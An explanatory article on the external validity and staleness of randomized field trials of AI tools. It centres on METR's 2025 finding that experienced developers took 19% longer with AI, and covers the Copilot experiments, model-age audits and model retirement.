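# External validity and staleness of field trials of AI systems

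## What a field trial of an AI tool measures

In a field trial of an AI tool, people do real or realistic work with and without the tool, and researchers compare their performance. The researchers usually assign the tool at random, either to people or to pieces of work. Such trials have covered programming, legal analysis, and tasks relevant to biological weapons, where the concern is that a chatbot might help someone build a weapon. The results inform decisions about whether a firm should pay for a tool and whether a company can safely release a model, as well as forecasts of how soon AI might speed up AI research.

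External validity is how far a result holds for people, tasks, settings, tool versions and dates other than those of the trial. Staleness is a result's loss of relevance to current systems because they have changed since the measurement. Field trials are prone to staleness because they take months to run and write up, and by the time anyone reads the result, the company has usually replaced the tool, often several times. A stale result can still be accurate, but it describes a tool that fewer and fewer people use.

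In early 2025, METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, ran a trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish their tasks when they were allowed to use AI. Newspapers around the world reported the result that July, and people have since cited it for some claims it supports and others it doesn't. Telling these claims apart requires knowing what this kind of trial measures.

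### Random assignment and the time ratio

If a firm compares programmers who choose to use an AI tool with those who don't, the result can reflect that choice as well as the tool's effect. The users may be keener or better at their jobs, or they may save the tool for tasks that suit it. Assigning the tool at random removes the effect of choice, because the assignment doesn't depend on the programmer or the task. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, a set of proposed standards from 2026, distinguishes such trials, which randomize people's access to AI and measure their performance, from benchmarks, which score a model's outputs against a fixed set of test questions.

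A trial can randomize people or tasks. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) reports a trial that randomized people. The researchers hired 95 freelance programmers in May and June 2022 and split them at random into two groups. They gave one group GitHub Copilot, an early AI coding assistant, with a one-minute introductory video, and set everyone the same standard task of building a basic web server. In *How much does AI impact development speed* (2024), Paradis, Grey and colleagues had 96 Google engineers do one complex task like those they might meet at work, and estimated that three AI features cut the time by about 21%, with a wide margin of error.

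The alternative is to let each person do some tasks with AI and some without. This compares programmers with themselves, so differences in skill between people matter less and a trial can use fewer participants. But a programmer who knows which tasks allow AI may do them in a different order or in a different mood.

Something also has to stand for "productivity". Several trials count output: lines of code, or pull requests, which are proposed changes that a programmer submits to a shared codebase. AI can push these counts up without any more work getting done, since its code may be wordier and people may cut one change into several. Time on a task that the researchers fixed before the coin flip is harder to inflate in this way. It yields the time ratio:

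time ratio = average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed

A time ratio of 1 means tasks take the same time with AI as without it. The speedup, which forecasters often call "uplift", is one divided by the time ratio. If tasks take 19% longer with AI, the time ratio is 1.19 and the speedup is 1 ÷ 1.19, or 0.84x, which is a slowdown. If tasks take 18% less time, the ratio is 0.82 and the speedup is 1.22x. If they take half the time, the speedup is 2x.

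Converting a change in time into a speedup causes confusion because people say "percent faster" for both. Published summaries of the Copilot trial give its result as "56% faster", which is a 2.27x speedup if it means 56% less time (a ratio of 0.44), but only 1.56x if it means a 56% higher rate of work. METR's researchers use "speedup" and "slowdown" for changes in time, though they acknowledge in a footnote that the words properly refer to rates. The gap between the two readings is small near zero and grows quickly. A 10% cut in time is a 1.11x speedup, while a 90% cut is a 10x speedup.

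Converting an average speedup to a time ratio (time with the tool divided by time without it) doesn't give the average time ratio. Suppose one forecaster expects no speedup (1x) and another expects 3x. Their average speedup is 2x, which corresponds to a time ratio of 0.5. But their time ratios are 1 and 0.33, which average to 0.67, or a speedup of 1.5x. Both calculations are correct, so anyone who compares a forecast in one unit with a result in the other should know which of the two the forecaster averaged.

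### External validity, and the place of time in it

Random assignment gives good grounds for believing that the AI tool caused the difference in this trial, but no grounds for conclusions about anything outside it. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002) give the classic treatment of this gap in *Statistical Conclusion Validity and Internal Validity*, a chapter of their textbook on experiments. They separate four kinds of validity. Statistical conclusion validity concerns whether treatment and outcome vary together, and by how much. Internal validity concerns whether the treatment caused that variation. Construct validity concerns whether the things in the study deserve the general names researchers give them, for instance whether "time to an accepted pull request" deserves the name "productivity". External validity concerns whether the causal relationship holds across different persons, settings,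 treatments and outcomes.

Shadish and colleagues insist that validity is a property of inferences, never of designs. On their account, only a particular conclusion drawn from a trial can be called valid or invalid, and the same trial may support one conclusion well and another badly. Donald Campbell, who introduced the distinction between internal and external validity in 1957, later recalled that students at the time had the impression that randomization took care of everything. He wanted a name for the threats to validity that randomization did not remove.

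In a trial of an AI tool, the persons are the workers, including their skill at the job and at using AI. The settings include the workplace and the kind of task. The treatment consists of the model, the software around it, and any instruction the workers received in using it. The outcomes are what the researchers recorded, such as time, quality or effort.

Some versions of this list include time. Cook and Campbell's 1979 version named persons, settings and times, but the 2002 version replaced times with treatments and outcomes. *Weighing People Rather Than Food*, a framework for psychologists, lists timeframes with populations, settings and outcomes. Conjointly's *Research Methods Knowledge Base*, an online textbook, describes generalization as never certain and dependent on the degree of similarity to the persons, places and times of the study.

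Time seems to affect programming only through changes in the people, setting, treatment or outcome, but it is still useful to list it separately for AI because so many of these change together. When a company releases a new model, the treatment changes. Users then get more practice and take on different kinds of task, and firms rearrange their work around the tool. A reader who checks only whether the model is the same will catch the first of these changes and miss the rest. The 2026 guidelines on AI trials list rapidly changing systems as a threat to external validity and advise treating a single study as information about one specific configuration, not about AI in general.

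### METR's early-2025 trial

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) set out to test the best AI tools available at the time on real work by skilled developers. METR recruited 16 developers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to, and paid them $150 an hour. They worked on their own projects, with which they had an average of five years' experience and 1,500 recorded changes. The projects averaged over a million lines of code and about ten years of age, and had strict standards for new code.

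Each developer listed tasks they wanted to do anyway, such as fixing bugs, adding features and tidying code. Where possible, they broke larger tasks into pieces that took two hours or less. They then estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. After that, a simulated coin flip assigned the task to "AI allowed" or "AI disallowed". The order matters because a developer who already knew the result of the flip could have trimmed or padded the task to suit.

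On AI-allowed tasks, developers could use any AI tool, or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI agent that can search and edit files and run commands, and they mostly ran it with Anthropic's language models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid for the subscription and trained each developer in a half-hour call. On AI-disallowed tasks, developers could search the web but not use generative AI. Developers recorded their screens and reported their own working time, including time spent on changes a reviewer requested.

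The developers finished 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. The AI-allowed tasks took 19% longer (confidence interval 2% to 39%; METR, 2026).

This figure is not a plain ratio of two averages. The plain ratio comes out at 1.34. Chance had put slightly bigger tasks in the AI-allowed pile, where developers' own forecasts of the time without AI averaged 116 minutes, against 106 in the other. So Becker and colleagues fitted an equation that allows for difficulty:

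log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + ε

T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the coin flip allowed AI and 0 if not, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is the variation the equation doesn't explain. Because the equation uses logarithms, e^β is the ratio of time with AI allowed to time without it, for tasks with the same forecast. An estimate of β near 0.17 gives the ratio of 1.19. The researchers also calculated the interval in logarithms and then converted its two ends, so it extends slightly further above 19% than below.

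The result holds up fairly well under different calculations. On tasks with both measures, the slowdown is 25% based on screen recordings and 24% based on the developers' own time reports. It is 20% without 25 early tasks that the researchers randomized by a different method.

The paper became famous because its result contrasted with what people had expected. METR asked the developers for their estimates before each task and again at the end. It also asked 34 experts in economics and 54 in machine learning to predict the result from a detailed description of the trial, and offered them up to $50 (for some, $100), with smaller payments for larger errors.

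| | Change in time with AI | Time ratio | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' forecasts beforehand | 24% shorter | 0.76 | 1.32x |
| Developers' estimates afterwards | 20% shorter | 0.80 | 1.25x |
| Economics experts | 39% shorter | 0.61 | 1.64x |
| Machine learning experts | 38% shorter | 0.62 | 1.61x |
| Measured result | 19% longer | 1.19 | 0.84x |
| Confidence interval | 2% to 39% longer | 1.02 to 1.39 | 0.98x to 0.72x |

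None of the 54 machine learning experts predicted a slowdown; the most pessimistic forecast no change. Even after doing the work, the developers believed AI had saved them a fifth of their time. They misjudged the overall effect but ranked their tasks sensibly. Their forecasts of how long individual tasks would take correlated reasonably well with the real times (0.64 with AI, 0.59 without), and AI didn't slow them down on the tasks where they expected the biggest savings.

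Developers who noticed the AI slowing them down could have stopped using it, so the ratio should not have risen much above 1. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for why it did and found evidence for five. One is over-optimism, since people who believe a tool saves time will keep using it even when it doesn't. The other four concern how well the tool fit the work. The developers already knew their projects very well, and the projects were large and complicated. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time checking and repairing its output. The AI also lacked much of the necessary knowledge about these old codebases, which only their maintainers had. The evidence was mixed or missing for ten explanations and pointed against the other six. The researchers call this analysis speculative because 246 tasks are too few to divide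 into many subgroups.

*Are developers finally out of a job* (Recht, 2025) disputes the margin of error and objects to calling the study a randomized controlled trial, since all 16 participants worked under both conditions and the "treated units" are supposed to be the tasks. The objection has some merit. If developers differ in how much AI helps or hinders them, 246 tasks from 16 people provide much less information about other developers than 246 tasks from 246 people would, and the equation above does not account for this. In METR's breakdown, about three quarters of the developers were slower with AI and the rest were not. The interval of 2% to 39% is therefore best read as uncertainty about these developers and their tasks. It is probably too narrow for experienced open-source developers as a group, and it does not apply to programmers in general.

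The METR trial tested more current AI tools than most studies of its time. In *METR's AI productivity study is really good*, Goedecke, an engineer who often complains about AI studies, praised it above all for using state-of-the-art models and tools. Becker and colleagues compared their trial with six earlier software trials and could not confirm that any of the six had used a model more capable than GPT-4, which by mid-2025 was well behind the most capable systems available.

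The researchers also listed what their result does not show, and the list closely matches the dimensions of external validity. They do not claim that AI fails to speed up many or most software developers, since their participants and projects were not representative of software development (persons and settings). They think a substantial speedup in small new projects, or in code that a programmer doesn't know, would be quite consistent with their data. They make no claim about work other than software. They leave open that better ways of using the same models, with more computing effort per request or better prompts, could have produced a speedup even in this setting (treatments). They also do not claim that AI in the near future will fail to speed up these same developers on these same projects (time). METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), from the same summer, calls the result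 a snapshot.

The list should also include outcomes. The trial measured time, but some developers said that working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. They may have been mistaken about their speed, or they may have thought the easier work was worth the extra time. The time ratio doesn't show which, and ease may matter to an employer who wants to keep tired programmers from leaving.

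### Three questions that people put to one trial

Readers bring at least three different questions to a number like 19%.

The trial measured the tool's effect on a particular group of people at a particular time. Subject to the concerns about its sample of 16 participants, it found a time ratio of about 1.19, with a margin of error, for experienced maintainers using mostly Cursor and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in the first half of 2025. This result will never go out of date because it describes the past, but for the same reason hardly anybody needs it except as a starting point for answering other questions.

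Others, such as managers and labour economists, want to know what current tools do for typical users. Estimating this from METR's figure requires adjusting for newer tools and for the differences between typical users and the maintainers of famous old codebases. These adjustments may go in different directions, and their sizes are unknown until someone measures them. A junior programmer in an unfamiliar codebase might gain much more from AI than METR's developers did. A newer tool might be more reliable, or it might tempt people to hand over tasks that it then gets wrong. METR has tried to update the figure with a follow-up trial from August 2025. The raw results lean towards a speedup, but METR considers them unreliable.

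The remaining question is what current tools could do for practised users, which typical use doesn't show. For estimating how fast a determined laboratory could move with AI, the relevant evidence would come from people who have spent months using the tools on work arranged to suit them, with carefully set up systems. This setup is usually called elicitation, and it includes the prompts, software, computing budget and training that get a system to show what it can do. METR's trial provides only weak evidence on this question. In the researchers' own opinion, its developers used AI about as well as the researchers did. The only developer with more than fifty hours of Cursor experience was faster with AI, but one person's result proves little.

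Much of the disagreement over the trial comes from confusing these questions. Someone who cites the 19% in late 2026 as a reason to doubt today's coding agents is treating a measurement of past tools on unusual users as one of present tools on typical users. Someone makes the opposite error when an engineer who has reorganised her work around AI reports a threefold speedup and they take it as what the average office will get. Her report, if accurate, is evidence about potential, but such reports can be wrong, as the developers in METR's trial misjudged even the direction of the effect. Neither kind of evidence refutes the other, since a low average in ordinary use is compatible with large gains for a few.

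As a rough guide, the further a question is from the trial's own people, tool and date, the more its answer depends on assumptions the trial did not test. The trial is still a better starting point than an impression, because a forecaster who adjusts a measured 1.19 at least has to state each adjustment.

### Why forecasters want a check on benchmarks

Most forecasts of AI progress rest on benchmark trends, particularly the trend in METR's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, often 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Benchmarks are cheap to repeat and produce long, smooth curves, but it is unclear what those curves mean for work. METR (2026) points out that AI companies can train on any task a computer can grade automatically, which makes it hard to build gradable tasks that don't overstate real-world performance.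 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, asks in *Where is my ten minute AGI* why people still spend so much of the day writing emails if AI can do most tasks that take an hour.

METR found some direct evidence of such a gap when it gave 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects to early-2025 AI agents. The agents often wrote code that worked but that nobody could use as it stood, because of missing tests, poor formatting or general untidiness. An automatic grader that only runs the code would have passed it. The sample is tiny, but the finding fits the complaints of developers in the trial.

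A field trial catches this kind of failure because it counts the time spent on repairs. Becker and colleagues told their recruits that they were also running one because benchmarks saturate quickly. A model that can make any progress on a task is often close to doing it perfectly. In contrast, a weak model may already save a person a little time, while a much stronger one may still be some way from replacing them, so the time ratio can keep changing over a long stretch of progress. A speedup among working programmers might also be an early sign of AI speeding up AI research, which interests some forecasters. Field trials are slow, though. A lab can run a benchmark on a new model in days, while METR needed most of half a year to produce a single data point.

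## Finding out which system was tested and how old it is

When METR's paper came out, Anthropic was already selling newer models than the ones in the trial. Before interpreting a trial's result, it helps to find out which system the participants used and when they used it.

A reader needs seven items: the model, its exact version, the product people used it through, the harness, the dates of data collection, the publication date and the date of reading. The harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, files, memory and the ability to act. People often skip the product and the harness because the model's name seems to cover them. But a programmer who pastes questions to Claude into a browser has a very different system from one whose editor lets Claude search the codebase and run commands. For METR's trial the record looks like this:

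| Item | METR's trial |
|---|---|
| Model | Mostly Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Exact version | Clear for 3.7 Sonnet; two different models shared the name 3.5 Sonnet |
| Product | Mostly Cursor Pro, though developers could use any AI tool or none |
| Harness | Cursor's agent, which searches and edits files and runs commands |
| Data collection | February to June 2025 |
| Publication | 10 July 2025 |
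| Reading | 4 December 2026, as an example |

Many studies don't report when they tested the system, which makes its age harder to work out. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, used a language model to extract details from 4,757 full papers that evaluate AI systems, and found an explicit test date in only 18.4%. Where the date was missing, they assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication.

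### Calculating model age

Model age is the number of days between the release of the newest model tested and the date on which the result appears or somebody reads it. Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, uses the same measure at publication. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025, so for METR's trial:

age at publication = 24 February 2025 to 10 July 2025 = 136 days

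age at reading = 24 February 2025 to 4 December 2026 = 648 days

For a reader in December 2026, the model is 648 days old, and 512 of those days have passed since publication. The model would be just as old for that reader if METR had published the paper the day after the last task. Quick publication gives people more time to use a result while it is fresh, but it doesn't help people who read it later.

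Dating a trial by its newest model also gives the lowest age. The developers in METR's trial also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a name Anthropic gave to two models, released on 20 June 2024 (385 days before the paper appeared) and 22 October 2024 (261 days before). A reader can get a more cautious figure by using the model that participants used most, if the researchers reported it. For a label with no version, such as "ChatGPT", Iacono counts from the release of the product family, which may be long before the release of the model that answered.

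A paper can also have more than one publication date. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) described a trial with 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble, in which individuals with AI performed as well as two-person teams without it. The paper came out as a working paper in 2025 and in a journal in June 2026. Age at publication is best calculated from the first public version, since people could start citing the result then. The journal date makes the evidence look more recent to readers who assume that a 2026 article is about 2026 tools.

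### Releases and other changes since the trial

A model's age in days is easy to calculate but doesn't measure how much AI has changed. Iacono calls this age "calendar distance" and distinguishes it from two other distances, which his audit didn't measure. Generational distance is the number and size of the releases that have followed the tested model. For example, two models can both be 200 days old when one has no successor and the other has four. System distance covers changes around the model: how long it reasons before answering, whether it can search or use tools, what it remembers, and which model the company's software sends a request to.

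For METR's trial, the count of newer models starts before publication, because Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, while the trial was still running. By mid-July 2026, the company had also released Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, Fable 5, Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5, counting only models that Gringras and Salahshoor or Iacono mention. That makes at least nine newer Claude models, and the true number is higher because neither paper set out to list them all. Developers in the trial could use any company's tools, so releases by OpenAI, Google and others count as well.

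A count of releases treats small updates and big jumps alike. Gringras and Salahshoor instead measure distance with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score and sets GPT-5 at 150. On that scale Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 142.0 and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, scores 149.9. The median paper in their sample tested a model 10.45 points behind the best one publicly available at the time of testing, a wider gap than the one between the two Claude models. Among the 746 papers that stated their test date and tested a model with a score, however, the median gap was only 3.52 points. The larger figure is therefore less reliable than it looks, since researchers who report dates may also choose models more carefully, or the assumed 180 days may be wrong for many of the other papers.

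They also point out that model age doesn't measure differences between models released together. Companies often release a cheap model and a stronger one at about the same time, and a study can test the cheap one. Anthropic released Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus on the same day, and Opus scores higher on the index. A trial of Sonnet in that first week would have had a model age of almost zero but would still have tested a weaker system than the best one on sale.

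System distance is the hardest to quantify. Iacono notes that when requests to Fable 5 triggered its safeguards, Anthropic could pass them to Opus 4.8, so a reader who knows the model's name still can't be sure which model answered. In METR's case, a reader would have to compare Cursor as it was in spring 2025 with whatever programmers use now. Some of the difference will have come from better models and some from better software around them, and a reader can't tell from the release dates how much came from each.

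### The Copilot field experiments

Some trials name a product and leave the reader to work out the model. One much-cited example is *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025), which analysed three experiments on GitHub Copilot. Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and an anonymous electronics manufacturer each gave the tool to a random subset of their programmers to decide whether to adopt it, and shared the data with the researchers. At the time, Copilot suggested the next lines of code as a programmer typed.

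Microsoft began its experiment in September 2022 with 1,746 developers, about half of whom received an email inviting them to sign up. In the first two weeks, 8.5% of those invited signed up. Two reminders in February 2023 raised the share to 42.5%. By April, coding assistants had become well known, developers in the comparison group were asking for access, and Microsoft ended the experiment early. Accenture's experiment ran from July to December 2023 with 320 developers in Southeast Asia. It added a training session and encouragement from managers, and a little over 60% of the invited developers started using the tool. The manufacturer sent invitations to 3,054 developers in a random order during September and October 2023, so the last teams waited about six weeks longer than the first.

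Many invited developers never used Copilot, so a plain comparison of invited and uninvited developers would understate its effect on those who did. Cui and colleagues corrected for this with a method called instrumental variables. Suppose an invitation raises use of the tool by 40 percentage points and raises output by 10%. If the invitation affects output only by getting people to use the tool, then the 10% must come from those 40 in every 100 people, and the effect on them is 10 ÷ 0.4, or 25%. This estimate applies to people whom an invitation persuades, and the effect may differ for those who would ignore it.

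Copilot raised the number of pull requests a developer completed each week by an estimated 27.4% at Microsoft (standard error 12.9), 17.9% at Accenture (18.7) and 54.0% at the manufacturer (42.6). A standard error measures how much an estimate might vary by chance, and only Microsoft's result is clearly distinguishable from zero. The researchers then combined the three estimates, giving more weight to the more precise ones, and obtained the headline figure of 26.08% (10.3), with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 46%.

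Cui and colleagues weight each experiment by one divided by its squared standard error, which gives about 64% of the weight to Microsoft, 30% to Accenture and 6% to the manufacturer. Within each experiment, their method also gives more weight to the weeks in which the two groups differed most in their use of Copilot. At Microsoft, those weeks fell around March 2023. So although the paper's draft is dated June 2025, its result depends mainly on Copilot as it was in spring 2023. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that, if Copilot improved during the study, this weighting changes which effect they are estimating.

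The paper describes the tool as the version of Copilot that existed in 2022 and 2023. The nearest thing to a release date is June 2022, when GitHub opened Copilot to the public. The blogger jsr6720, in *msft accenture and f100 swe walk into a bar*, cites a version of the paper from 5 September 2024. By then the product was about 27 months old, though the model inside it may have been newer if GitHub had upgraded it during the experiments. The public trial registry is a poor guide to when the tool was tested. Peng (2024), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High Skilled Work*, registered the trials after they had finished and gave their dates as January 2022 to May 2024. That is roughly the span of the data, which include months before anyone was invited and months after everyone had access.

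The combined estimate of 26% excludes an earlier experiment that Accenture abandoned after a layoff hit 42% of its participants. Including it, with guesses about who had used Copilot, lowers the estimate to 21%. After developers adopted the tool, reviewers at Microsoft approved a larger share of code, but at Accenture a smaller share of attempts to compile code succeeded. Less experienced developers were more likely to take up Copilot and gained more from it. The version of *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* accepted by *Management Science* reports the same 26.08%, and CRS's *Case Studies of How Generative Artificial Intelligence is Changing Work* summarises the experiments for the US Congress. Anyone applying that summary to present-day coding agents would be relying on results from an autocomplete tool.

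*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026) is the journal version of a 2023 working paper on an experiment with management consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The consultants used GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, so the model was at least 33 months old when the journal version came out.

| Trial | System | Data collected | First published | Headline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
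| Freelancers building a web server | GitHub Copilot | May–June 2022 | 2023 | "56% faster" on one task |
| Cui and colleagues, Microsoft | GitHub Copilot | Sept 2022–Apr 2023 | Sept 2024 | 27% more pull requests |
| Cui and colleagues, Accenture | GitHub Copilot | July–Dec 2023 | Sept 2024 | 18% more, but could be zero |
| Cui and colleagues, manufacturer | GitHub Copilot | Sept–Oct 2023 | Sept 2024 | 54% more, but could be zero |
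| *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* | GPT-4 | 2023 | 2023 | 12–25% gains on 18 consulting tasks |
| METR | Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, mostly in Cursor | Feb–June 2025 | July 2025 | 19% longer |

METR published within weeks of finishing, while Cui and colleagues' paper appeared about 17 months after Microsoft's experiment ended. Gringras and Salahshoor assume 180 days, which would be badly wrong for both, so any default is only a rough guess when a trial's dates can't be found. The headline results in the last column also measure different things (time, pull requests, performance on set tasks), so they shouldn't be read as a trend.

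### How old the tested models usually are

METR's 136 days was fairly quick for this literature. Iacono audited 40 studies of generative AI that appeared between 18 July 2025 and 17 July 2026. The newest model in each study was a median of 281 days old when the study came out. The median was 395 days for the 25 journal articles and 56 days for the 14 preprints (the remaining study was a laboratory's own report). Ages ranged from 11 to 939 days, and the middle half fell between 75 and 478.

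Of the 40 studies, 35 included at least one model whose developer had already released a successor in the same family. Seven gave a version precise enough to identify the model, such as a dated snapshot. Three reran some of their tests on a newer model before publishing. Some preprints were also out of date when they appeared. In three posted on 15 July 2026, the newest model tested was between 455 and 722 days old.

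These figures have weaknesses. Iacono chose the 40 studies himself to cover a wide range of subjects, so they are not a random sample, and he says the counts describe only those studies. Nobody else screened or coded them, and he refined the rules as he went. He produced the paper in two days with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, which found candidate studies, compared dates and helped draft the text. Iacono checked the sources, made the coding decisions and published the coding for every record so that others can look for errors. The gap between journals and preprints also needs care, because many journal articles circulate as preprints first, so the findings may already have been public for part of the 395 days.

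A larger study, *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026), found a similar trend in 11,628 medical papers from January 2023 to June 2026. The average gap between a model's release and a paper's publication grew from about four months to eighteen. The median randomised trial tested a model released 21 months earlier, compared with three months for preprints. Half of the trials specified which model version they had used, the lowest share of any kind of empirical study.

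Bin Tareaf and colleagues argue that trials lag mainly because researchers choose old models, not because trials take a long time. Their evidence is that 62% of randomised trials tested a model family its developer had stopped updating, and that among studies of families still being updated, trials were no further behind than other designs. I'd expect slow trials to produce much the same pattern, though.

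A trial that began in 2023 with that year's ChatGPT and finished in 2025 would fall into the discontinued group because it took two years. Excluding that group therefore removes the slow trials from the comparison and leaves only 22 trials. Choice of model probably matters, but this comparison can't rule out that speed matters too.

A trial can also become harder to reproduce once a company withdraws the model it tested. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, collected 8,931 mentions of specific models in the abstracts of 5,242 biomedical papers from 2022 to early 2026, and looked up each model's actual or planned retirement date. In about 42% of the mentions, that date fell within two years of the paper's publication. In 2.9%, the model had already been retired when the paper came out. A third of the 172 papers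 that mentioned Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared after Anthropic retired it in October 2025.

Wolfrath and colleagues left out vague names such as "ChatGPT", which they couldn't match to a model, so their total omits papers that are even harder to reproduce. They also used a language model to read the abstracts, checked 50 papers by hand, and give two different totals for the abstracts they collected (61,077 and 65,955). The 42% shows that the problem is common, but it isn't accurate to three figures.

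The same study lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet as retired on 19 February 2026, 224 days after METR published its results. After that, researchers could no longer get the newest model in METR's trial from Anthropic to repeat the experiment. If a new trial with a new model finds a speedup, they can't run the old model alongside it to separate the new model's effect from that of the developers' extra practice.

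### When the model changes during the trial

All of these calculations assume that participants used one system from start to finish. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run trials of this kind, and several described changes to the model as a serious problem. One, identified as Expert N, had been planning a cybersecurity study. At first the public models could run code and install programming tools. Later, the same model under the same name began refusing more requests, and the team could no longer get the earlier version. Expert N said that if researchers missed such a change during a three-month study, they would not be making a like-for-like comparison.

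If an update to the AI system reaches every participant at once, the comparison between people with and without AI can stay fair, but the result describes the effect of a changing system over the course of the trial. If only some participants have the new version, people in the same group receive different treatments, which Paskov and colleagues count as a threat to internal validity. Longer studies are at greater risk, since a workplace trial that runs for months will probably go through several updates, while an afternoon in a laboratory leaves little time for one.

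Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in the first month of METR's trial, so developers could use a better model on later tasks. This matters less than it would have in a trial of Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone, because METR set out to test the best tools of early 2025 and let developers choose among them. The 19% slowdown is therefore an average over the tools developers used across several months. Splitting the AI-allowed tasks by date might show whether the newer model helped, but there were only 136 of them, too few to detect anything except a large difference.

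The interviews don't establish how often silent changes happen or how much they affect results. The sample was small, mostly American, and recruited partly through the interviewees' own contacts. Wolfrath and colleagues say their own figures have a related limitation, because a model that a company still lists as available may have changed and their method can't detect that. Researchers can avoid some of this problem by fixing the model version in advance, though that has drawbacks. When a published trial didn't fix a version, the dates of data collection are often the best description of the system, since a reader can at least check them against the developer's release notes.

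## Judging whether a newer model would change the result

A model age of 648 days doesn't show how far METR's result is from what a trial would find today. Iacono, who proposes the measure, cautions that age is not an effect size and doesn't imply a fixed penalty per month. A new release may barely change performance on a task the old model already did almost perfectly, but on another task it may turn a tool that people had to correct constantly into one they can use without supervision. He suggests asking which part of a conclusion depends on the tested system being close to the current one. The answer can differ between two findings from the same trial.

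### Types of claim and how fast they age

Iacono sorts claims into four types. Claims about current capability, such as a model's accuracy or whether it can do a task, are very sensitive to a major new release. Claims about how a product behaves, including its speed, cost and refusals, can go out of date even without a new model, because companies also change the software around the model. Error patterns are less predictable, since a newer model may make fewer mistakes but in the same places. Claims about people and institutions, such as whether workers trust a tool, often change more slowly, though they still depend partly on the model. Iacono presents this as a reporting aid and has not tested whether different reviewers would sort claims the same way.

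The claim that AI can't do a task goes out of date fastest because a single release can make it false. Iacono's example is SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, on which OpenAI reported 33.2% for GPT-4o and 74.9% for GPT-5. The claim that AI fails most of these problems therefore held for GPT-4o but not for GPT-5. The two tests used different tools and settings, so the change of model may not explain the whole gain.

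Average time saved also depends heavily on capability, but a better model affects only some parts of the time spent working with AI, which includes prompting, waiting, checking, repairing and the work the person still does alone. In METR's screen recordings, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it. If a newer model had removed both, the time ratio would have fallen from 1.19 to about 1.04 (1.19 × 0.87). To produce a clear speedup, the model would also have had to save developers time in prompting or take over some of the work they were still doing themselves.

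### Sorting METR's findings

The table below gives a rough picture of how the four types apply to METR's trial. The entries in the right-hand column are judgements, and some have little evidence to support them.

| Finding in early 2025 | Type of claim | Likely effect of a newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks took 19% longer with AI | Capability | Large enough that the direction could change |
| Developers accepted under 44% of AI suggestions | Capability | The share should rise |
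| Developers spent 4% of their time waiting for AI | Product behaviour | Unclear: agents may run for longer while people do other work |
| AI agents' code worked but lacked tests and documentation | Error pattern | Fewer failures, possibly of the same kind |
| Developers wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work with AI | Error pattern | Unclear |
| AI slowed developers more on tasks they knew well | People, partly capability | The size should change, but the ordering may last |
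| Developers thought AI had saved them 20% of their time | People | The error may shrink even if their judgement doesn't improve |

A better model could make the finding about familiar tasks only partly out of date. It could speed everyone up, including on code they know by heart, and still help most where people know least. Trials with other models give some indirect support for the idea that people who know less gain more. Less experienced developers gained more from Copilot in Cui and colleagues' experiments, and weaker translators gained more from better models in an experiment described below, but neither study tested familiarity with a particular project.

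Dubach, a blogger, argues that the gap between how much time developers thought they had saved and how much they had really saved is more robust than the 19% figure. This is partly right, because people's own estimates of time saved probably remain poor evidence. A newer model doesn't make anyone better at timing their own work. But the gap also depends on the measured time saved, which goes out of date quickly. If current tools do save developers 20% of their time, the belief that was wrong in 2025 is now correct by accident, and the gap has closed.

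New surveys alone can't show whether a newer model would change a trial's result. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 how much more value they were creating with AI, and O'Reilly, a technology publisher, reports the answers as gains of 1.4x to 2x. Without a measurement of the same people's work, the answers don't show whether the gap between reported and measured gains has closed.

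Trust is also a finding about people, and it can change without following capability. Dubach cites the software site Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, in which the share of developers with a favourable view of AI tools fell from 70% to 60%. In the same survey, 66% said their top frustration was output that was almost right. The tools were improving over this period, but more use may have given people more chances to notice mistakes.

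Findings about limits on how quickly an organisation can check and release work seem more likely to last, though METR's trial provides little evidence about these limits because time spent after review differed only slightly with and without AI. O'Reilly describes an analysis in which CircleCI, a company that runs automated checks on software, examined 28 million runs across thousands of teams. The number of runs rose by 59%, but for the median team the number on the main branch, which holds the accepted version of the code, fell by 7%. The share of builds that succeeded was 70.8%, a five-year low.

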